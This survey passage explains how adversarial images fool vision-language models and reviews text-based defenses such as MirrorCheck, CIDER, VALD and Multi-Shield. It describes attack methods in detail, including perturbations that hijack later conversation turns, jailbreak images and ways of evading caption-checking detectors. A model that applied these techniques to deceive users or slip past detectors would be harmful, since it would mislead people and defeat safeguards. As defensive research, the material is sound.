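# Defenses that use text to detect or repair adversarial images

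## Adversarial images and the texts that can be checked against them

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misreads it. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers first studied the effect in image classifiers, which assign one label to a picture, and later in vision-language models, which take an image, usually with some text, and respond in text. Chat assistants that accept photographs are vision-language models.

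Most of these attacks alter only the image. The attacker often can't change the text around it, such as the labels a classifier chooses from, a user's question, or a caption on a web page. Defenders can therefore compare the model's reading of the image with text the attacker did not write. If the two disagree, the defender can flag the image or use the text to adjust it towards its correct reading. Whether this works depends a good deal on which text the defender picks and what the attacker wanted from the model.

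### How an image-only attack works

A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255. The attacker takes a clean image $x$ and adds a perturbation $\delta$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are common.

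Some attacks limit how much of the image they change, rather than how faint the changes are. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changes only 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides an image, and it produced arbitrary captions 94–96% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect a defense tuned to faint noise across the whole image to work against this attack.

Finding $\delta$ is an optimization problem. Suppose a photo shows a dog on a lawn, and the attacker wants the caption "a set of tools on a workbench". The attacker runs the photo through the model, computes how probable that caption is, and works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make it more probable. The attacker then adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. This loop, called projected gradient descent (PGD), may run for twenty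 steps or two thousand. A person still sees a dog in the resulting image, but the model's caption describes tools.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave the model BLIP-2 a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, which it captioned correctly. They then perturbed the picture towards the description "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and BLIP-2 described it as a pencil drawing of a sports car.

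Both of these attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker chooses the wrong output in advance. Targeted attacks were already possible against the captioning systems of a decade ago. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), the attack produced the exact chosen sentence in 95.8% of cases. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) reports success rates above 90% for targeted attacks on models that answer questions about pictures.

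An untargeted attack aims to produce any wrong output, but papers differ on what counts as wrong. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the text differs from the model's output on the clean image. Read literally, this criterion includes a reworded caption that is still true, which no consistency check could or should flag.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly in which direction to change each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the text the model returns, so they usually build the image against a surrogate, a substitute model with public weights, and hope it also works on the target. White-box access is fairly realistic. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare images against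 a known open vision encoder and use them on any system built on the same encoder.

Keeping a model's weights secret is not much of a defense by itself, because attacks built on surrogate models now reach commercial models too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, optimized images against eight open encoders at 16/255 and never queried the commercial models while building them. They report success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bar for success was fairly low, since an attack counted if the captions of the attacked and target images had a similarity score of at least 0.3. All three of the target's keywords appeared in only 19%, 16% and 10% of cases, respectively, so the attack shifts the description towards the target far more often than it reproduces the target in full. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature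 Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% against newer models, including the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### How CLIP matches pictures to words

Many text-based defenses rely on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training on 400 million captioned images pushed the embeddings of a picture and its description to point in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors.

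*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes how to classify a picture with CLIP. The user puts each class name into a template to make prompts such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the prompts, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the dog photo has the embedding (3, 4), "a photo of a dog" has (5, 12), and "a photo of a cat" has (12, 5). Their lengths are 5, 13 and 13.

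$$\cos(\text{image}, \text{dog}) = \frac{3\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 12}{5 \cdot 13} = \frac{63}{65} \approx 0.97$$

$$\cos(\text{image}, \text{cat}) = \frac{3\cdot 12 + 4\cdot 5}{5 \cdot 13} = \frac{56}{65} \approx 0.86$$

The "dog" score is higher, so CLIP answers "dog". If an attack shifts the image embedding to (4, 3), the two scores swap and CLIP answers "cat". The attack does not move the text embeddings, which makes them attractive to defenders as fixed reference points.

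Real scores are much lower than these. Zhao and colleagues used one common version of CLIP to compare images with randomly chosen sentences. Unrelated photographs scored about 0.14, pictures generated from the sentence scored 0.31, and attacked photographs, optimized directly to match the sentence, scored 0.57. This matters for any defense that uses CLIP to judge whether an image and a caption agree, because the attacked photographs scored higher than genuine illustrations on the model under attack.

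A captioning model writes a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a list of classes, so a targeted attacker tries to raise the probability of a whole sentence. Often, attacking the image encoder alone is enough. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked only the image encoders of three models, at 8/255, then measured how often the generated description could pick out one of the image's true captions from the full set. For one of the models, InstructBLIP, the rate fell from 37.8% to 1.9%, which shows that its language model did almost nothing to offset the attack on the encoder.

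A classifier's errors are limited to the labels on its list, whereas an attacker can make a captioning model output nearly anything. But a full sentence gives the defender more to check than a single label does.

### Detecting an attack and repairing the image

Detection flags an image as adversarial but doesn't recover the correct answer, so the system refuses the image or passes it to a person. Repair, also called purification, changes the image or its embedding so that the model's output is correct again. Xing and colleagues, for instance, counterattack by adding a second perturbation of up to 4/255.

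MirrorCheck, a detector by Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), draws a new picture from the model's caption and compares it with the original. In one configuration, it flagged 91.7% of attacked images (the true positive rate) and mistakenly flagged 8.5% of clean ones (the false positive rate). This gives an overall accuracy of 91.6% on equal numbers of attacked and clean images. When the attacker knew the detector's image encoders and optimized against them as well, the basic version's accuracy was between 55% and 75%.

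The usual number for repair is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defended model still classifies correctly. It means little without the name of the attack and the budget. Cui and colleagues' results for an undefended CLIP on everyday photographs show how far it can swing:

| Attack on CLIP | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.2% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 31.0% |
| PGD | 51/255 (visible noise) | 6.6% |
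| APGD, a variant with automatic step sizes | 51/255 (visible noise) | 0.15% |

A defense's score on adversarial images should be reported with its accuracy on clean images, because a repair applied to every image can damage unattacked ones. A high score against an attacker who did not know about the defense also doesn't establish how well it would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense.

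### Who wrote the text

A defense that uses text to check an image can choose among several texts, some more trustworthy than others. Knowing who wrote each text helps in judging how far to trust it.

The defender writes the class prompts and the attacker cannot change them, so they are fully clean text. But the attacker may know them. In the standard white-box attack on CLIP, the attacker uses the defender's own classification prompts to compute the perturbation. The prompts also cover only the classes the defender thought to include.

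Cui and colleagues asked the model LLaVA whether each class was present in the image, included a short description of the object in each question, and took the most confident answer. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 48.3% to 65.3%. Part of that gain seems to come from an easier test, since the new method chose among only 20 candidate classes and accuracy on clean images also rose, from 87.5% to 98.4%. On ImageNet, a larger set of labelled photographs, clean accuracy rose from 28.1% to 90.6%, which can't have much to do with robustness. They also attacked only the image encoder and did not test an attacker who took the existence questions into account.

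**The user's question** is normally clean too. Zhao and colleagues' threat model does not let the attacker change the input text. But a question may contain very little information about the picture. "What is in this image?" fits any image. "What colour is the dog's collar?" is far more useful because it presupposes a dog, so if the model identifies tools instead, its output conflicts with the user's question.

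The question also affects whether the attack causes a wrong answer. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, LLaVA got the colour of an attacked plane wrong but correctly answered whether the photo was taken at sunset. Across a large set of visual questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 64.4% under PGD at 8/255, a much smaller drop than in describing images. Accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what" and least on those beginning with "is", "has" or "can", which mostly concerned things at the edge of the scene.

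Informative text in the prompt can also distort a test of robust accuracy, which may then measure reading comprehension. On a set of science questions with pictures, LLaVA lost under three percentage points while its image encoder's accuracy dropped from 42.9% to 10.1%. Cui and colleagues' explanation is that the question text alone is often enough to find the answer. In another test, they put a description of the correct object into the prompt, and BLIP2-T5 scored 98.4% under a strong attack, slightly above its 97.7% on clean images. They suspect that the model ignored the picture and took the answer from the description, without any repair to its view of the image.

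Some images come with a caption, as on web pages and in product listings and news archives. Such a caption can be very informative, but its value as evidence depends on how independent it is of the attacker. A caption written by a news agency is good evidence if somebody later tampered with the picture. But if the attacker uploaded both, the caption is worse than useless, because the attacker can caption a dog photo "a set of tools on a workbench" and perturb the photo so that the defender's model matches it to that caption.

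Attacks that alter both an image and its caption are an established line of research. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests such attacks by giving several models 5,000 altered pairs and asking whether the image and caption match in content. One of the attacks, SGA, succeeded 66.6% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 91.1% against LLaVA-Mistral-7B. A defender who relies on captions therefore needs a reason from outside the pair to believe that the caption and image have separate origins.

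A caption written by the attacked model can't be trusted to describe the image, because the attack works by changing what the model writes. The caption can still help detect the attack. If the model captions a dog photo as tools, the mismatch between the caption and the pixels is evidence of an attack. MirrorCheck relies on this mismatch, so it needs neither a trusted caption nor a clean copy of the image.

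An automated defense still relies on another model to interpret the image. If the attack also fools that model, the defense misses the mismatch between image and text. Zhao and colleagues' score of 0.57 is the extreme case, where the checking model is the same CLIP model the attacker optimized against. Using a different model is not automatically safe either, since surrogate attacks have succeeded against commercial systems.

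Fares and colleagues argue that the attacker faces conflicting requirements, because a malicious caption has to be far from the picture's real content but must stay close to it to pass the check. This argument is reasonable for attackers who want a false caption, but many attackers want something else.

### Attacks that leave no mismatch to find

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes the clearest case. An attacker posts an attractive picture online, such as one of a little-known landmark, with a perturbation of at most 8/255. A user downloads it, gives it to a vision-language model and asks where the place is, and the model answers correctly. The picture stays in the model's context, as pictures in chats usually do, while the conversation moves on to other topics. Many turns later the user asks which stock to buy, and the model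 recommends GameStop because the attacker built the image to produce that answer.

The method is a small change to the usual optimization. The attacker maximizes the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct answer to an ordinary first question and the planted answer to the trigger question, which comes after some intervening conversation. The attacker also varies the length of that conversation during optimization, so that the effect does not depend on when the trigger comes. Optimizing with up to 8 turns gave images that still worked in conversations of up to 27. Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful only if the planted answer appeared after the trigger and no trace of it appeared in any earlier turn. By this standard, they found successful images for all three open models they tested, in every scenario, though the rates varied and each scenario used only 20 images. The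 attacker needs the weights of the model or of its public base version. Images optimized on Qwen3-VL also worked on two models fine-tuned from it, but Schlarmann and Hein leave attacks on models available only through an API as an open problem.

In the scenarios built on ordinary photos, the first question is a request for a caption, and the attacker trains the image to return the same caption that the clean image would get. A detector that compares the caption with the picture therefore finds that they match. Checking the final answer instead doesn't help much, because "Buy GameStop" isn't about the picture and so neither matches nor contradicts a photograph of a landmark.

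An attacker can get part of this effect without trying. Luo and colleagues found that an image optimized for one prompt rarely produces the planted output under other prompts, so if the attacker targets a particular question and the defender's detector requests a caption, the caption may well be correct. Their own method, CroPA, produces images that work across many prompts, and these are probably easier to catch by checking captions. CroPA's standard target is the reply "unknown" to every prompt, which would look odd as a caption.

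Other attacks change the tone of a model's answers but not the facts. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes perturbations that act as hidden instructions, making the model's answers lean towards a chosen sentiment or political slant while staying relevant to the picture. A caption can then describe the right scene in a hostile tone, which a comparison of subject matter is unlikely to detect.

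Other attacks create a mismatch, but a very small one. *Replace-then-Perturb* (2024) changes what the model sees in place of one object and keeps the rest of the image's meaning intact. *V-Attack* (2025) does something similar and tests the result with both a general caption and a question about the altered object. If the model sees a cat instead of a dog, but the lawn, fence and child stay the same, most of the caption is still true. A similarity score for the whole image may hardly change. A question about the animal would target the altered object, but the defender has to know to ask it.

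Deleting an object is even harder to notice. *ADVEDM* (2025), which deals with models that make decisions for robots, describes one attack that adds an object to the model's reading of a scene and another that removes one. Both preserve the rest of the scene and aim for a decision that is valid in form but wrong in fact. After a removal, every statement in the model's caption can be true, and the missing object is hard to notice because ordinary captions often leave things out.

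## Checking whether the image agrees with the caption, the question and the model's answers

The consistency check that needs the least compute encodes the image and the model's sentence about it with CLIP, then flags the image if their cosine similarity is low. It needs no training or image generator, but it barely works. Fares and colleagues ran it as a baseline for MirrorCheck on twelve combinations of victim model and attack, and it scored between 0.51 and 0.62. These scores appear to be accuracies, and random guessing would score about 0.5 because half of the test images were clean.

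They ran several other detectors on the same attacks, adapting some that other researchers had built for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse):

| Detector | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | The image and the model's answer | 0.51–0.62 |
| Voting | Five models' answers about the same image | 0.57–0.70 |
| CIDER | Image-text similarity before and after denoising | 0.77–0.87 |
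| SmoothVLM | Answers about the image and about copies with altered patches | 0.74–0.87 |
| JailGuard | Answers about the image and about filtered copies | 0.79–0.89 |
| DPS | Answers about the image and about cropped copies | 0.81–0.95 |

The four detectors that alter the image and look for a change all score at least 0.74, while the two that use the unaltered image score at most 0.70. This makes sense because the attacker tunes a perturbation to exact pixel values, so blurring or cropping tends to weaken it, but a photo of a dog still shows a dog. However, the scores come from one team's own versions of its competitors' detectors, and none were measured against an adaptive attack.

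### Why the plain similarity score fails

Fares and colleagues distrust direct image-text similarity because models like CLIP handle word order and relations poorly. Such a model may treat a sentence roughly as a bag of words and give "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" nearly the same embedding. A caption with the right objects in the wrong relationship would then pass the similarity check.

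This weakness is real, but it probably isn't the main reason for the scores in the table. In many of those tests the target was a randomly chosen caption, so the attacked model described a different scene. Even a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, should be able to distinguish scenes as different as an avocado-shaped armchair and a Porsche.

A likelier explanation is that the attacks change the quantity the detector measures. The transfer attack in these tests moves the image's embedding in a surrogate encoder towards the embedding of a picture of the target scene. If the detector's CLIP model resembles the surrogate, it will score the attacked image as a match for the false caption. Zhao and colleagues' attacked photographs, which outscored genuine illustrations, would pass a check that used the same CLIP model. An attacker has little need for an adaptive attack, because the ordinary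 one already raises the score.

### Comparing the image with a fixed list of texts

A defender can use CLIP to compare an image with more than one sentence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, which are separate from the class names that the attacker is trying to swap. They expect a perturbation that pushes an image from "ship" to "frog" to also disturb its similarity to many other texts, in ways that a clean image of a frog would not show.

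The detector reduces the 70 similarities to 43 numbers. Most of them give each category's average score, highest score, spread of scores and total positive similarity. Others measure whether related prompts get similar scores, how far the pattern of scores is from that of clean images, and how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the 43 numbers into an alarm score.

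Vashagh and Razavi-Far report results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Across three small-image datasets, three CLIP-style models and five attacks, AUC ranged from 91% to nearly 100% when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack. When the detector had trained only on PGD, AUC was 90% or more on the other four attacks.

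A much simpler detection score, CLIP's confidence in its top class, did better than the profile against four of the five attacks on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset with one of the CLIP models. On the STL-10 dataset, it scored only 58% to 91%, so the profile's advantage is mostly that it performs more consistently across settings.

Against attacks that also optimized against the detector, its AUC fell to 77–82% on CIFAR-10 and 81–86% on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances between embeddings did worse under the same protocol, averaging 65–75%. The paper describes the attack only as detector-aware and gives no loss function, so the attack's strength is hard to judge.

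Removing some of the detector's measurements in an ablation gave results that fit the pattern in Fares and colleagues' table. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the category scores alone caught 74% of PGD images. Adding the measurements of change under small alterations raised this to 88%, the largest gain from any single addition, and the full detector caught 93%. Processing the altered copies also takes most of the computing time. A full check takes about 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with about 6 for the confidence score.

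### Multi-Shield: abstaining when CLIP disagrees

Multi-Shield protects an ordinary image classifier, the kind that assigns one label from a list. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*, run CLIP next to the classifier and have the system answer only if both pick the same class. CLIP chooses among prompts such as "Picture of a parrot". If the classifier picks class $j$ and $P_i$ is the prompt for class $i$, the rejection score is

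$$R(x) = \max_i \cos(x, P_i) - \cos(x, P_j)$$

$R$ is the difference between the highest CLIP score for any class and the CLIP score for the classifier's choice. It is zero when CLIP and the classifier agree, and Multi-Shield abstains whenever it is above zero, so there is no threshold to tune. The toy dog photo from earlier scored 0.97 for "dog" and 0.86 for "cat". If an attack makes the classifier answer "cat", $R$ is 0.11 and Multi-Shield abstains. To prevent this, the attacker must also change CLIP's embedding of the photo so that "cat" scores highest.

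Villani and colleagues tested this with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at 8/255 on six datasets. Their robust accuracy counts an abstention as a success, unlike the usual measure. If the attack always fools an otherwise undefended classifier, all of its "robust accuracy" with Multi-Shield comes from abstentions. The table gives some of their results in percent. The last three columns show how often the system avoided a wrong answer under attack.

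| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with Multi-Shield | Attacked, no Multi-Shield | Attacker unaware of Multi-Shield | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, CIFAR-10 | 94.8 → 92.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 20.4 |
| Adversarially trained model, CIFAR-10 | 88.7 → 87.0 | 66.8 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| Adversarially trained model, ImageNet | 75.1 → 67.1 | 27.0 | 89.4 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-50, Food-101 | 80.3 → 77.3 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 74.4 |
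| ViT-B/16, Food-101 | 86.2 → 83.4 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 27.9 |

Multi-Shield added only 1 to 7 percentage points for adversarially trained models (those trained on attacked images) when the attacker knew about the defense. The gain appears much larger when the attacker ignores CLIP, because CLIP is then in effect classifying an image that wasn't altered to fool it.

The adaptive results for standard classifiers vary a lot, and I would be careful with the high ones. <br>

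The ResNet-50 and each CLIP model fall to 0% under the same attack when used alone. The combined score of 74.4% may mean that few perturbations can fool both models at once, or that this attack was bad at finding them. The ViT-B/16 was the weakest of the three standard classifiers on all four datasets where Villani and colleagues compared them. It is a vision transformer, like the CLIP encoders they name, so a perturbation that fools one may carry over more easily to the other. A defender who copies this design should probably pair the classifier with a checker of a different architecture.

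Multi-Shield's score still fell less than that of Deep Neural Rejection, an older rejection method that checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's internal layers. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, Deep Neural Rejection scored 96.1% against an attacker unaware of the defense and 0% against one who knew about it.

The method adds one pass through CLIP at run time. On clean images, the system abstains whenever CLIP gets the class wrong, so accuracy drops by 7 to 8 points on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, but by less than one point on STL-10. The method also depends on meaningful class names, because CLIP can't match an image to a label such as "Class 1".

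### Asking several models

Multi-Shield has two models vote on a short list of labels. Fares and colleagues' voting baseline extends the idea to free text. It sends the image to five vision-language models, including the victim model, and raises an alarm if their answers differ too much. It scored only 0.57 to 0.70.

They don't explain the poor result, but voting is harder with free text than with class labels. Two captioning models can correctly describe the same clean photo as "a man on a beach" and "waves under a cloudy sky". The detector must tolerate that much disagreement, so it can miss an attack that causes no more than that. Attacks that transfer between models cause the opposite problem, because several of the five models may make the same mistake and agree with each other. Voting also takes five times as much computation, and Fares and colleagues report scores for it only against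 attackers who were not trying to fool the panel.

### CIDER: using the question

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the image with the user's question instead of the model's answer. Its detector, CIDER, looks for images that an attacker has optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests. The question is useful even though the user may well be the attacker, because the optimization tends to put some of the harmful request's meaning into the image.

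Xu and colleagues first checked this by pairing 40 harmful requests with five attacked and five clean images and measuring cosine similarity with LLaVA's encoders. For almost every request, the attacked images were closer to it than the clean ones. But the scores varied so much between requests that no single cut-off separated attacked from clean images. The plain CLIP score has the same problem.

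CIDER therefore measures a change. It runs the image through a diffusion denoiser, a model that removes noise in small steps, for 350 steps and computes a new embedding every 50. It flags the image if, at any of these points,

$$\cos(\text{question}, \text{original image}) - \cos(\text{question}, \text{denoised image}) > \tau$$

Denoising an adversarial image removes part of the perturbation, which makes the image less similar to the request. Clean images have no perturbation to remove. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of clean images passed when paired with harmful requests.

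CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 pairs of harmful requests and attacked images. The pairs came from 160 requests, so the test seems to have used only about five images. CIDER detected 81.4% with a second set of requests and 93.9% with images from a different attack. JailGuard, which compares a model's answers about altered copies of an image, detected between 32% and 94%, depending on the model it protected. LLaVA complied with 60% of the harmful requests on its own and with none when CIDER screened its inputs.

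CIDER adds about one second per image, whereas JailGuard made each query take eight or nine times as long. CIDER's harm to ordinary use is a much more serious problem than the delay. It lowered models' scores by roughly 30% on MM-Vet, a benchmark of everyday questions about pictures.

That is far more than you would expect from a 5% false alarm rate. Xu and colleagues attribute it to CIDER refusing to answer whenever it flags an image. The calibration may also be to blame. They set the threshold using harmful requests paired with unrelated photos, where the similarity was already low and could not fall much. An ordinary user asks about something in the picture, so the similarity starts higher, and a denoiser that blurs the relevant detail can lower it even when there is no attack. Anyone adapting CIDER should set the threshold using real questions paired with the images they refer to.

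Passing the denoised image to the model instead of refusing removed most of this harm but made the defense much weaker. The paper reports no adaptive attack, but it shows that denoised images could still jailbreak the model for many requests. Denoising therefore leaves some of the attack intact, and an informed attacker could try to build on what remains.

### VALD: comparing the answers with one another

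*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) is designed for attacks that produce a false but harmless-looking description. It tries to detect the attack and recover the right description, using very little computation on most images and a lot on a few.

VALD first makes ten altered copies of the image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. The victim model's vision encoder embeds the original and all the copies in one batch. If the copies' embeddings are close enough to the original's on average, VALD treats the image as clean and returns the model's normal answer. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that 5% of them fail.

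For an image that fails, the vision-language model describes the original and each of the ten copies. A small text model turns the eleven descriptions into embeddings, and VALD compares how each description relates to the rest. If they all roughly agree, VALD keeps the original answer. If any two differ too much, it sends the descriptions, without the image, to Gemma-3-27B, an open language model. VALD prompts Gemma to keep what most descriptions share and drop what appears only in the original image's description. In one example, the original image's description is of a coconut beauty product, but most of the copies' descriptions are of a snowy park with a wooden bench, so the final caption describes the park.

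Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 MS-COCO photographs with three fairly small models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL-4B. It passed 93% to 96% of clean images and caught between 91% (for Qwen3-VL) and nearly 100% of attacked ones. Many of the attacks it missed seem to have barely changed the caption. The researchers also scored the final captions by their similarity to human-written ones. For LLaVA, Zhao and colleagues' attack cut this score from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD brought it back to 0.716.

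Text contributes less to detection here than one might expect from the design. The image-only stage clears about 95% of clean images, and comparing the descriptions clears at most another 1%. Text matters mainly in the final stage, where it helps reconstruct the answer.

With VALD, a clean image that passes the first stage takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without any defense, and an image that goes through every stage takes 22.9. SmoothVLM takes 52.7 seconds because it runs its full procedure on every image. When 95% of images were clean, VALD averaged 3.8 seconds per image, but only about 57% of the images it flagged were adversarial. False alarms matter less than they do for CIDER, because a flagged image still gets an answer. When Kadvil and colleagues ran VALD's full procedure on every clean image, LLaVA's caption score rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.733.

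When VALD applied its thresholds from MS-COCO to another photo collection, Flickr8k, it still caught nearly all attacks but flagged more clean images.

No attack in the paper targets the whole detector. The closest is M-Attack, which crops the image repeatedly during optimization so that the perturbation survives cropping. Against it, a version of VALD that used only crops had a caption score of 0.359, compared with 0.360 for no defense and 0.673 for the mixture of alterations. This is good evidence for using a mixture, but an attacker could try optimizing over crops, masks, blur and compression together. If that worked, the altered copies would stay close to the original and their descriptions would agree on the same false scene, so the majority vote would confirm the attacker's caption.

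Something similar happened without an attacker planning it. For a noisy picture of two motorcycles, the model reported three in most of the altered copies, and Gemma's final answer was three. Using more copies doesn't always help. Against M-Attack, going from ten copies to twelve lowered the caption score from 0.673 to 0.640.

### Asking the same thing in different ways

PDA (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) alters the question and keeps the image fixed, the reverse of VALD. A language model rewords the user's question several times and splits each version into small questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present, what colour it is or how many there are. The vision-language model answers them all. For multiple-choice tasks, PDA takes a vote, and for captions, a language model merges the answers into one text.

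The language model writes these questions without seeing the image, so the perturbation can't influence them. Disagreement among the answers could be used to flag adversarial images, though PDA doesn't do this. With five rewordings and four small questions for each, the full version makes 20 calls to the vision-language model and 27 to a language model. The lightest version drops the small questions and makes five calls to the vision-language model and one to the language model.

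PDA assumes that a perturbation that works for one wording will fail for others. That often holds for ordinary attacks, but rewording should help much less against CroPA's images, which work across many prompts. PDA's threat model gives the attacker the victim model's weights, but that doesn't mean the attacker also has access to the defense. The paper reports consistent gains with small losses on clean images, but an attacker who optimizes over rewordings would be a much harder test.

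### Combining image, caption and question

PDA comes closest to checking an image, a caption and a question together, but there may be no published detector that scores all three against one another. Such a detector could also compare the caption with the user's question, which the methods above don't do. A language model can make this comparison without the image, so the attacker has no image encoder to fool at that step. But the comparison doesn't help when the question would fit any image, and it could flag a clean image when a user asks about something that isn't there.

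These defenses have also rarely been tested on current models. The newest model in the CIDER and VALD experiments is Qwen3-VL-4B, from 2025, and the only commercial one is GPT-4V, which Xu and colleagues used with CIDER. None of those experiments covers the 2026 commercial models that surrogate attacks have transferred to.

Attackers have started to optimize for agreement between image and caption. *FAIRP* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up images in a knowledge base before answering. The attacker perturbs an image so that the system retrieves it for the wrong queries, and adds an optimization term that keeps the captioning model's original caption probable. The stated aim is to stop people from noticing an odd caption, but the same term would also help the attack evade a detector that reads captions. The perturbation still changes the image's retrieval embedding, so comparing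 that embedding directly with the true caption might reveal the attack.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* gives a rare measurement of what this kind of optimization costs both sides, in a neighbouring problem.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents CASCADE, a detector that searches training data for planted image-caption pairs that would teach a model to respond to a hidden visual trigger. Its AUC was 98.7% against ordinary planted pairs and between 93.9% and 95.8% when the attacker made image and caption agree. In the hardest case, catching every planted pair meant flagging 11.4% of clean ones. Making image and caption agree also weakened the attack, which succeeded 78.7% of the time without any defense, compared with 90.3% for a version that optimized only the trigger and left the captions alone.

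## Regenerating the image from its caption and comparing the two images

MirrorCheck generates an image from the model's caption and compares it with the input image. If an attack makes the model describe a photo of a dog on a lawn as tools on a workbench, the generated image will show tools and look nothing like the photo. If the caption is correct, the generated image will show a different dog on a different lawn, but it should look much more like the photo. The method needs no training and works with any model that can describe an image.

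### From image to caption and back

The defender first asks the model under attack, $F$, to describe the input image $x$ in response to a prompt $p$. A text-to-image generator, $G$, then draws a new picture from the resulting caption $t$. It starts from random noise $\eta$, so the same caption gives a somewhat different picture each time. Finally, an image encoder, $I$, turns both pictures into embeddings, and the score is their cosine similarity:

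$$t = F(x; p), \qquad x_{\text{gen}} = G(t; \eta), \qquad s(x) = \cos\big(I(x),\, I(x_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

MirrorCheck flags the image if $s(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$.

Fares and colleagues mostly used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022, and the image encoders of five CLIP models. Two of the encoders, RN50 and RN101, are convolutional networks, and the other three, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, are vision transformers.

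With the captioning model BLIP as the victim and RN50 as the encoder, clean images scored 0.699 on average, and images attacked with Zhao and colleagues' transfer attack scored 0.395. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.547, would pass a typical clean image and flag a typical attacked one. Individual scores vary, so some images fall on the wrong side of the threshold. This configuration reportedly flagged 90.5% of attacked images and 9.6% of clean ones.

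Each encoder needs its own threshold because the encoders' scores are on different scales. In the first version of the paper, the average RN101 score for BLIP was 0.805 on clean images and 0.619 on attacked ones. A score of 0.65 would therefore suggest a clean image with RN50 but an attacked one with RN101.

### Why MirrorCheck compares two images

Comparing the caption directly with the image would take much less computation, but that check did only slightly better than guessing in the same researchers' tests. They say they compare two images because models like CLIP handle word order and relations poorly. Generating an image from the caption doesn't fully avoid this problem, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. If a photo of a dog chasing a man is falsely captioned "a man chases a dog", Stable Diffusion may well draw the dog chasing the man, and the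 false caption could then pass.

There are better reasons to compare two images. As Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out, an attack can change a model's prediction and leave the similarity between image and text looking plausible. Image-to-image scores also seem to have more room between a match and a mismatch. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements with one CLIP model, pictures generated from a sentence scored only 0.17 higher against it than unrelated photographs did. The corresponding gap for BLIP and RN50 is about 0.30. (A wider gap helps only if the scores of individual images don't spread out just as much.)

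The practical advantage of comparing two images is probably that any image encoder will work, so the defender can pick one that the attacker is less likely to have used. Comparing an image directly with its caption requires an image encoder and a text encoder trained together, which in practice means CLIP or a close relative. For the image comparison, Fares and colleagues also tried two ordinary classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-50.

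### The caption as a compressed image

Fares and colleagues justify MirrorCheck by describing it as an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an input into a short code and the other rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar kinds of input well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual. In MirrorCheck, the captioning model compresses the image into a sentence, and the generator rebuilds the image from that sentence.

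They write the two halves as probability distributions, as in a variational autoencoder:

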